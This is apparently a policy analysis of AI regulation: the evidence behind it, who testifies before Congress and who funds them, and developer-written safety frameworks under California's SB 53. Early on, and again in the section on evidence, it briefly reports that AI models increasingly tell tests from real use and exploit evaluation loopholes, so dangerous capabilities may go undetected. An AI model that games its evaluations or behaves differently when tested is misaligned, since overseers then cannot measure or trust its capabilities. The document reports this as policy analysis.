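Model evaluations can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is good evidence that the companies took the possibility seriously, but weaker evidence that a novice could succeed, because failing to rule out a danger does not demonstrate it. It is also still hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials holds people back.

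Reassuring test results can also be weak evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that results can also be too high. A developer's general test may reveal little about how a system will work in a particular workplace. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that whoever deploys a system should have to show that the evidence applies there.

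Forecasts deal with systems that do not exist yet. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, told its newsletter readers about "AI 2040: Plan A", a new scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). A scenario sets out a specific sequence of events, which lets legislators see where a law might make a difference. But it describes only one possible course, and each added detail makes it more vivid and less likely to come true.

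Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that putting a probability on the risk from human-level AI is meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate it against. Casper and colleagues respond that scientists predicted ozone damage and global warming before detecting them, and that the predictions led them to look. These examples show that a forecast can be useful before there is proof, but AI forecasters have no theory comparable to the well-tested physics and chemistry that the atmospheric scientists used.

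In late 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This is strong evidence that worry isn't confined to a fringe, but poor evidence of the actual probability, because skill at building AI doesn't imply skill at predicting its effects. The respondents also gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same odds for the full automation of all occupations only by 2116, although the two questions are nearly equivalent.

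Expert opinion may not persuade everyone equally. When Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people in and around government, 96.0% of the Democrats trusted scientists at least partially to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7% of the Republicans.

Opinion polls measure what people think about AI, not how safe it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points AI researchers agree on, refers to business polling in which safety and risk are a leading obstacle to adopting AI. A witness could fairly use such a poll against the claim that safety rules only slow the industry down, since customers' worries slow it down too. The poll would not show that the worries are justified or that a particular bill would relieve them. Polls of voters have the same limits, though legislators may still care about them because voters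 elect them.

Analogies help most when they make a general point about evidence. Casper and colleagues cite the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. Even if one launch in ten were going to fail, nine successes in a row would still happen about 39% of the time, so they are weaker reassurance than they sound. A clean record so far is likewise weak evidence that a rare AI disaster will not happen. To show that AI has a fault like the shuttle's, a witness needs test results or incidents rather than an analogy.

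### How much evidence should a law need?

Several participants in the debate want strong evidence before they accept a law. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter bill on frontier models, and said that regulation must be based on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other Californian members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models.

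Rishi Bommasani, an AI policy researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors set out an academic version of this view in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, also in 2024. They argued that policies that commit a government to more should rest on better evidence of the risk. They wanted research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. Anthropic makes the same comparison when it sorts its models into safety levels. The comparison is useful because a model that only repeats what is in a library adds little danger, even if its answers look alarming.

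Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential but think that a high standard of proof can prevent people from gathering it. Companies decide what to disclose about their own systems, and harms that are easy to measure get more attention than subtle ones. Much of the research also comes from the companies that a law would affect, or from academics they fund. If legislators act only on existing evidence, they will neglect what companies keep private and what has not happened yet.

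The paper also notes that industries have often used a demand for proof to delay regulation. It compares Lofgren's letter to a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress, which opposed action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it does not show that the risks from AI are as real as those of smoking, and many people who ask for better evidence have nothing to gain from delay.

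Casper and colleagues apply the point about motives to Bommasani's article itself. It did not disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms. A note added in October 2024 said that some affiliations were missing but did not list them. The article should have disclosed these ties, though they do not make its argument wrong. Bommasani and colleagues have since published details of their company roles.

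The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding a release, while process regulation governs how they work, for example by making them assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. SB 53 is mostly process regulation, and Encode made much the same argument for it in its letter.

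The paper lists 15 measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protections and incident reports. By its count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully enacted nine, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each enacted one, a government institute that studies AI. The paper predicts companies will otherwise avoid writing down what they know. Lawyers already warn businesses that an engineer's email about a dangerous design can end up in court.

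One objection to process rules is the cost of complying with them. Casper and colleagues reply that these rules are much less burdensome than substantive ones, and that the largest developers have already promised to take some of the most demanding measures listed, though they may not have kept those promises. They also say that occasionally applying the rules to the wrong company would do practically negligible harm, but they give no estimate of it. This claim is plausible for registering a model, but less so for commissioning an outside assessment.

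Another objection is that process rules lead to stricter ones. The authors answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy should work. But some of their proposed measures would change behaviour directly. They want courts to be able to compare a company's safety documents with its competitors' so that developers raise their standards. A critic such as Thierer could reasonably say that this in effect regulates substance as well as process.

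The two groups agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues now recommend that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards and protect independent researchers from legal threats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for frontier developers to do reporting that generates evidence. Disclosure therefore has considerable academic support, even among people who want strong proof before a government does anything more drastic.

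Organisations still disagree about how much evidence to wait for before adopting stricter measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes that the evidence required should depend on how severe and how reversible a mistake would be. Where the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, it recommends asking whether the same action is justified under each. Incident reporting passes this test fairly easily, because it is useful whether the risks turn out to be large or small. A ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI wants, is much harder to justify if the risks are small, so its supporters have to argue that a mistaken decision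 not to ban it could never be undone.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance which evidence would trigger which response. People who disagree about whether or when a danger will appear could then still support the same law. But if the trigger depends on a test result and the model can recognise the test, the evidence may not arrive in time.

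## Who gets invited to testify, and who funds them?

In Congress, the majority party largely decides which witnesses a committee hears. Committee staff look for likely witnesses and often interview them before the chair sends an invitation. Senate committees generally try to include a range of views, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), but they may invite witnesses from only one side. They also choose the order of speakers, sometimes so that one witness can answer another.

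Minority-party members of a House committee are entitled to at least one day of testimony from witnesses they choose, if a majority of them ask before the hearing ends. The Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations. Minorities rarely invoke either rule. The Congressional Research Service describes the House version as a "backstop", because the majority usually agrees informally to some of the minority's witnesses. Even when a minority demands its day of testimony, the chair picks the date and the committee decides what testimony is relevant.

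The minority party had one witness at each of two House hearings on AI in 2025. The House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists five witnesses for 5 June and marks only Bruce Schneier, of the Harvard Kennedy School, as the minority's. One of its subcommittees heard three witnesses on 17 September, and the committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) identifies Nicol Turner Lee, of the Brookings Institution, as the minority's. Kak was probably the Democrats' choice at the May hearing on the moratorium, which would explain why she was the only witness to oppose it. A lopsided panel therefore reflects which party controls the committee and is poor evidence of how experts are divided.

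Thierer also testified on 5 June, so he appeared before three different House committees in four months. The House gave the R Street Institute's view of state AI laws much more attention that year than the number of people who share it would explain.

Members can avoid these negotiations by holding a private event. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bipartisan briefing on the dangers of AI for 16 September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). The planned speakers were the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. The organiser of such a briefing doesn't need a committee chair's consent, but also doesn't have to invite anyone who disagrees.

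### The Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the most detailed study of who spoke at AI hearings and what they said. It covers six hearings on AI oversight, with about 15 hours of testimony, held by the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology while Democrats controlled the Senate.

Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but the paper's figures conflict. It gives 21 witnesses in one place and 16 participants, 10 of them from industry, in another. The appendix names 21 people. The recount below uses Leach's own labels.

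| Label in the appendix | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and academia or research | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| Academia only | 3 |
| Academia, formerly civil society | 1 |
| Government | 1 |

Industry's share was 38% on the strictest count, 52% when people who also had an academic or research role are included, and 62% when former staff are added. The broader counts include some of the industry's critics. Yoshua Bengio, for example, is in the mixed industry and academic category, although he had signed a 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Industry was certainly the largest group, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong. Nobody on the list represented an AI safety group.

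Leach used thematic analysis, reading a text for recurring ideas, to find out what the witnesses and senators believed. Leach marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes and wrote memos about which understandings of AI the participants shared. Leach looked especially for beliefs that rest on older ideas of technological progress or present the industry's interest as the public's, and found three.

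One claim at the hearings was that AI will bring enormous benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company was building tools that might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, though its current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat. Leach argues that senators often left out such uncertainty. Another of the paper's examples supports this less well, because Senator Dick Durbin spoke only of AI's "potential" and of what drug companies "could" do.

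Another shared belief is that nobody can stop AI. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause in development. Leach thinks this belief discourages senators from trying to slow AI down or limit the power of the companies that build it.

The third belief, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies are building technology that carries American values, so strict regulation looks foreign. Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach. Senator Chris Coons asked how the country could promote AI that strengthens open markets and democracy.

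The order of events weakens the claim that senators took these ideas from industry witnesses. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, but Dally did not testify until the third. Coons spoke at the first hearing, four hearings before Gupta testified. Other executives made related points at that hearing, so they may have influenced the senators, but both groups may have been repeating the same commonplaces. Blumenthal's remark about cancer is the best example of possible influence because it came after Altman's.

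Leach also reads Blumenthal too harshly on the pause. Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers, which sounds like an argument for regulation. A senator can think a pause is unrealistic and still want safety tests or licences.

Leach writes openly as a critic of the industry, quoting the linguist Emily Bender's view that "AI" is a marketing term in the first footnote and treating many claims about the technology as hype in the background section. This standpoint is no reason to dismiss the findings, but it makes checks on the coding more important, and Leach reports no second coder. Leach also gives no count of how often people expressed or disputed each belief. The five senators quoted on the three beliefs are all Democrats. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that present harms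 went largely unconsidered. The study establishes that several influential senators voiced these beliefs, but not how common the beliefs were or where they came from.

The mix of witnesses also varies with the committee and the subject. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026, members questioned AI researchers, legal scholars and cybersecurity experts (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

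### Regulatory capture

Leach's concern is a form of the worry about regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a broad definition of capture: the process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, almost any successful lobbying counts, including Encode's. Most people who complain of capture mean, more narrowly, that an industry gets the rules it wants at the public's expense.

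Regulatory capture can begin innocently, when officials realise they do not understand a technology and ask the people who do, many of whom work for the companies a law would affect. AI is especially prone to capture, according to *Law Proofing the Future*, because it changes quickly, companies know far more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not involve corruption.

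Privacy law offers a precedent. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that at more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020, technology executives always described privacy as users' control over their data. Under that definition, a company can collect almost anything once a user has clicked "agree". Waldman also found that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer privacy, often adopted industry practice in its own guidance.

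Tran and colleagues cite two papers on corporate influence over AI regulation. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) examine regulatory capture in AI governance. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue more pointedly that companies use "AI safety" itself as leverage against regulatory oversight. If they are right, a developer's support for a safety bill should not automatically reassure a legislator.

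SB 53's heaviest duties fall only on the largest developers, so it does little to support the common suspicion that large developers back regulation because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. It is more plausible that a company would support a mild law hoping to avoid a strict one, and the amendments industry sought to SB 53 are a better test of that explanation.

People who fear capture draw opposite conclusions about regulation. Critics of the industry want legislators to rely less on companies for advice and to regulate them more firmly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* treats capture as a reason not to create a central AI regulator. It points out that AI also threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, the healthcare industry and others, who would have their own reasons to pressure a regulator. The risk of capture is therefore a reason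 to design an agency carefully, but it doesn't settle whether to create one.

### What witnesses must disclose

Legislators could allow for a witness's interests more easily if they knew who paid for the witness's work. The House has a "Truth in Testimony" rule for this purpose. *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, the form Ramzanali (2025) completed for a June 2025 hearing, sets out what the rule covers. A witness from outside government must list any federal grants, federal contracts or foreign government money received in the past 36 months and related to the hearing's subject. The witness must also disclose whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in the subject. The committee must publish the answers no later than a day after the witness appears.

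The House began asking witnesses about foreign government money in 2015, amid concern that think tanks were promoting their foreign funders' agendas without disclosing the relationship, according to POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*. It added a question about fiduciary roles in January 2021, The American Prospect reported. That question could reveal that a witness sits on an AI company's board.

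The rule does not require witnesses to name private donors, which is a serious gap because so much of the money in this debate is private. A think tank funded by an AI company can leave that funding off the form, and so can a safety group funded by a billionaire. The rule also covers only the witness and any organisation the witness represents. Asad Ramzanali gave his title as director of AI and technology policy but testified on his own behalf, so he did not have to list his employer's grants.

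Nearly five years after the 2015 change, the journalists Lytwynec, Sandoval and colleagues found that expert witnesses with potential conflicts often disclosed far less than even these limited legal rules required.

### Who pays the policy organisations

The House form does not cover private donors, so the public learns about them mainly from tax filings, lobbying records and the press. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) examined the activities of two of SB 53's sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project, in three Republican-controlled states. The Examiner, a conservative outlet, presented the groups as a liberal influence on Republican legislators.

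Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, the liberal billionaire and eBay founder. The Secure AI Project does not publish its donors. Its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker of Facebook co-founder and Democratic donor Dustin Moskovitz. The Examiner did not report a grant from Open Philanthropy to the project.

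In Nebraska, the two groups hired lobbyists from the same firm within days of each other in early January 2026. A Republican introduced a bill on AI safety plans on 15 January, and the groups spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there by mid-March. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, days before he introduced a similar bill. Encode also commissioned a poll that found support for the bill and sent the results to voters in mass text messages.

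Encode replied that it is nonpartisan and works with both parties. The Secure AI Project also said that it supports legislators of both parties, and that public support for regulating AI probably explains much of elected officials' interest in it. The records fit that account as well as the Examiner's. They show that the groups were involved early and probably worked together, which is unsurprising because they had sponsored SB 53 together. But the dates don't show whether a lobbyist or a legislator had the idea first. The donation to Fiefia deserves more scrutiny, though he had probably settled on a bill before he received it.

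In September the same outlet published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which reported that allies of Anthropic backed organisations that warn about AI. "Allies" is a vague term, and support from a company's allies is different from a grant from the company.

Market-oriented think tanks have comparable ties. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* describes the Abundance Institute as "tech-backed". Neil Chilson, the institute's head of AI policy, expected the moratorium on state laws to have a real chance. The phrase "tech-backed" identifies no donors or sums, so it is weaker evidence than the state lobbying records, but it is enough to justify asking Chilson the question the Examiner asked Encode.

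Companies also lobby directly. Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump* (2025) counts $314 million in federal lobbying by electronics and internet businesses in the first three quarters of 2025. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that opposes the effort to override state AI laws. Its total includes companies such as Apple and Amazon, which lobby on many issues besides AI. Even so, the total is far larger than the safety groups' $50,000 in Nebraska.

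Knowing who funds a witness can help legislators see what the witness may have left out. A legislator might ask a group with technology donors about the harms that a moratorium would leave unregulated, and ask a group funded by safety philanthropists what its bill would cost. But a funder's interest does not refute an argument. Encode told California's legislators that developers had no duty to publish their safety practices, which anyone could check against the law without knowing who funded Encode.

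Donors also tend to choose organisations that already agree with them, so shared views do not show that the money changed anything. Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, whom the Examiner quotes, sees nothing inherently wrong with a conservative group taking liberal money, but becomes sceptical when its positions shift as the money arrives. Such a shift is a better warning sign than shared views, and the Examiner describes none at Encode or the Secure AI Project.

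### Election spending

Much larger sums went into the 2026 congressional elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. The total combines money from donors who want different laws.

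*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it was spent on elections.

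The safety side sometimes spent more than its opponents. In a Democratic primary in New York, Public First spent about $15 million to support Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's law on frontier models, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters opposed regulation.

Elections affect testimony because the party that wins a chamber controls its committees and most of their invitations. The AI networks did little to influence which party won. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost.

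## What is the case for letting developers write their own safety rules?

Much of the testimony on frontier models is about who decides what a developer's safety framework requires. Under self-specification the developer decides, even if the law requires it to publish and follow the framework. Many supporters of this arrangement still want legislation. Anthropic, for example, backed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure rather than on what the company called "prescriptive technical mandates".

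### From a promise to a ban

The loosest arrangement is a voluntary promise. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a pledge to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, describes a company acting as the pledge required. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws, a decision no authority could have compelled.

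A stricter arrangement legally requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them decide its content. California's SB 53 takes this approach, and New York's RAISE Act does much the same. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, calls this type of rule "management-based", because a company writes its own risk-management plan and must then show that it complies.

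Government can also judge the developer's framework against a minimum standard. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, took a similar approach. Developers would have written their own safety protocols, but the bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, so a developer could have followed its protocol fully and still broken the law. The European Union's AI Act similarly obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, while a voluntary code sets out the details.

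Beyond this point, the government writes the standard itself. Hadfield's example is a 2024 Chinese draft that would require a model to correctly answer a fixed percentage of questions from a standard question bank.

Under a licensing system, nobody may release a model until an authority approves it. OpenAI publicly supported licensing in 2023. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues considered it as one option in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) because they thought self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection. Their co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. After Mythos, the White House briefly explored government review of models before release, and the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models once they had "been proven safe". The order that followed in June 2026 made the review voluntary.

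The strictest arrangement is prohibition, such as the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants.

Most of these arrangements can include audits. Illinois, for instance, now requires outside evaluation of frontier developers. But if the auditor checks only whether a company followed its framework, the company still writes its own safety rules.

### What SB 53 asks developers to write

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary. In the text held by AGORA, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

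- using national standards, international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing for them
- applying safeguards when the tests call for them
- reviewing whether the safeguards are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- bringing in outside assessors
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from theft or tampering
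- responding to serious safety incidents
- making sure that staff carry out the framework
- managing risks from the company's own internal use of its models

The law specifies which subjects a developer must address but lets the developer decide how to address them. For example, a developer has to explain its approach to national standards but doesn't have to adopt any. The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

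The ten subjects a framework must cover include adequacy, but the developer decides what is adequate. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant framework, breaks its own framework, makes a false statement about it or fails to report a serious incident. Omitting one of the ten subjects would presumably break the law, but covering all ten weakly probably would not. The developer must review its framework every year and may change it at any time without approval, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

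### A model that may help with cyberattacks

Suppose a developer suspects that its new model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. What happens next depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who sets the threshold | Who tests the model | What happens if the model crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | The developer | The developer and anyone it invites | The developer does what it promised, or changes its mind |
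| Duty to publish and follow its own framework | The developer | The developer, with outsiders if its framework provides for them | The developer must do what its framework requires or risk a penalty |
| Own framework judged against a government minimum | The developer, within limits set by government | The developer, whose results officials can challenge | The developer must add safeguards until it meets the minimum |
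| Standards written by government | Government | Whoever the standard names, using its methods | The developer must apply the safeguards in the standard |
| Licence before release | Government | The developer and the licensing authority | The developer cannot release the model without approval |
| Prohibition | The legislature, by defining what it bans | An enforcement agency, which must identify banned models | Nobody may build or release the model |

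OpenAI has faced nearly this situation. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company has designated as its framework under SB 53, sorts cyber risk into three tiers. A Tier 1 model offers little more than public sources do, or helps with known kinds of attack. A Tier 2 model substantially strengthens small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new type of attack given only a general goal.

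OpenAI wrote these tiers, tests its own models and makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached one. If it considers the remaining risk unacceptable, it doesn't release the model until it has added safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how an internal safety group advises the company's leaders on whether a model is safe enough to release.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, disclosed that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold, which is defined almost identically to Tier 3. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and promised to work with government agencies on testing. Eleven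 days later, it said it was rewriting its main safety document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI responded quickly, and no government had to order it to. The rule that mattered most came from its older *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards while a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold is still in development. California probably could not have fined OpenAI just for ignoring that rule, because the framework OpenAI designated under SB 53 covers models it releases and only in some cases models it uses internally. A materially false statement about how it managed a catastrophic risk would still have been illegal.

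In another respect, OpenAI's framework covers more than the law does. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a model that merely helps a human attacker may fall outside the definition. OpenAI's tiers include such help. This is some evidence that a company writing its own rules will sometimes exceed the legal minimum, although OpenAI uses the same document to meet European requirements.

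### Knowledge, testing and speed

One argument for letting developers write their own safety rules is that good rules depend on knowing what a model can do, and developers know this better than anyone else.

It is hard to dispute that developers know the most about their models. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that AI laboratories have "the most holistic information" about them. Hadfield explains why the gap between developers and regulators is wider than in most industries. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, and inventors who want a patent must disclose how their invention works, but frontier models cost tens of millions of dollars to train and companies keep their methods secret. An outside agency could not have reached OpenAI's conclusion about Astra unless OpenAI had given it access.

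But the conclusion doesn't follow, because people can know how dangerous a model is without knowing how much danger the public should accept. Hadfield says that present arrangements have a "democratic deficit" because private companies decide the acceptable level of risk with little government input. She thinks this matters less in fields like food safety, where people understand the risks well, than for a new technology that could affect almost every part of the economy.

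Government can also learn some of what developers know. Hadfield proposes that developers register their frontier models and confidentially tell government what tests they have run and what they know about the risks. The California experts likewise treated the companies' knowledge as a reason for disclosure. That knowledge is a good reason to let developers design many of the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them decide what counts as a pass.

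The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, puts more weight on the lack of settled methods for measuring how dangerous a model is. A detailed rule written now would make today's methods a legal requirement, and companies would work to pass a poor test.

In a letter opposing SB 53, the Business Software Alliance (2025) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that auditors had no comprehensive set of standards to apply. The bill at that stage required audits only from 2030, but the alliance thought even that might be too early. The alliance's *BSA Calls for Workable, Risk-Based AI Rules in California* makes a similar objection to two later Californian bills on AI audits and standards, which it says put "the cart before the horse". Meghan Pensyl, the alliance's policy director, told an Illinois Senate subcommittee in April 2026 that no professional body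 certifies AI auditors, and she preferred that companies assess their own systems (Pensyl, 2026). However, most of her testimony was about AI that helps to decide matters such as hiring and housing, and she wanted a single national law to deal with frontier models.

Hadfield largely agrees about the state of the science. She writes that drug companies know which risks to look for and how to run a clinical trial, but red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to behave dangerously, is still mostly improvised. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to share red-teaming results but did not say which tests to run.

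The best reply is that developers have to use the same immature tests, so a company's finding that its model is below the threshold is also weak evidence. OpenAI itself treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use.

Government could set an outcome instead of prescribing tests. Hadfield suggests, for instance, that a model should not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. This leaves the method open, but someone still has to decide whether a model meets the target. The auditing profession may mature slowly if no one has to hire an auditor, and an audit requirement that takes effect several years from now would give it time to prepare.

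The third argument is that AI changes faster than legislatures can rewrite laws. New York's legislators ran into this problem with the RAISE Act. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful "distilled" model (a smaller model trained on a larger one's output), an early version of the bill singled out such models. The legislators later removed the reference. CSIS thinks they probably realised that other techniques could produce small, powerful models that the bill wouldn't cover. A company can correct such a mistake in its own rules much more quickly.

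A developer that writes its own rules can just as quickly relax one that has become inconvenient. Anthropic warned in its letter supporting SB 53 that without the bill, laboratories could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". SB 53 requires a developer to explain a change to its framework, but allows the explanation to come up to 30 days after the change. OpenAI began rewriting its rules as a model neared its top threshold. This doesn't mean that OpenAI weakened them, but outsiders could not have stopped it from doing so.

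Legislatures can also delegate power to a specialist agency. The European AI Office can bring a smaller model under the strictest duties without waiting for a new law, whereas California's Department of Technology may only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The speed at which AI changes is therefore as much a reason to give power to such an agency as to leave it with companies.

### What publication and penalties add

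All three arguments could equally support passing no new law. Supporters of a legal duty to publish and follow a framework therefore have to show what the duty adds to a voluntary promise.

If developers publish their safety frameworks, outsiders can compare and criticise them, and a company with a weak framework may be embarrassed into copying a better one. But without common rules, these comparisons can mislead. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the reports companies publish with new models vary widely in detail, which can give the false impression that some models are safer than others.

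Practice shows signs of converging. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six state bills, the European code and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine included a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk reduction. However, CSIS attributes this largely to the same companies, academics and campaigners taking part in each process, so the similarity is weak evidence that publication spreads good practice.

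SB 53 also makes developers unnecessarily hard to compare. Its findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", but each developer chooses its own thresholds. OpenAI's three cyber tiers do not correspond to Anthropic's numbered safety levels, so a reader cannot easily tell which company would act sooner. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They send summaries of the risks from internal use confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and they do not have to publish a report on a model until they release the model. The public learned about Astra in August because OpenAI chose to announce it.

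The Business Software Alliance thought even this much publication was dangerous, because a detailed account of a company's safeguards might give attackers "a roadmap". That is a fair objection to publishing details of a particular weakness, but it is less persuasive against SB 53, which lets developers withhold information to protect cybersecurity or public safety. OpenAI's published tiers, for example, contain nothing that would obviously help an attacker.

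The other benefit is that a company can be punished for breaking its promises. The California experts pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any existing law. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Employees who work on the most serious risks can report the breach to the attorney general, and the law forbids the company from retaliating. This is the strongest argument for turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty, because the duty adds little burden for a company that already intends to keep its word.

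But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. It is much easier to prove that a developer broke a promise not to release any model that fails a named test than to prove that it broke a promise to make a holistic judgment. The law therefore gives companies a reason to replace precise commitments with vague ones, while publication gives them a reason to look serious. Which pressure is stronger depends on the developer, and companies' records are a better guide than theory.

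Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations. But only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write a framework, so the maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. That may be too much for a clerical mistake, but it is very little for knowingly releasing a dangerous model.

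### Large firms and small ones

Opponents of strict rules often argue that these rules protect large companies, which can afford a safety team or an outside audit more easily than small rivals.

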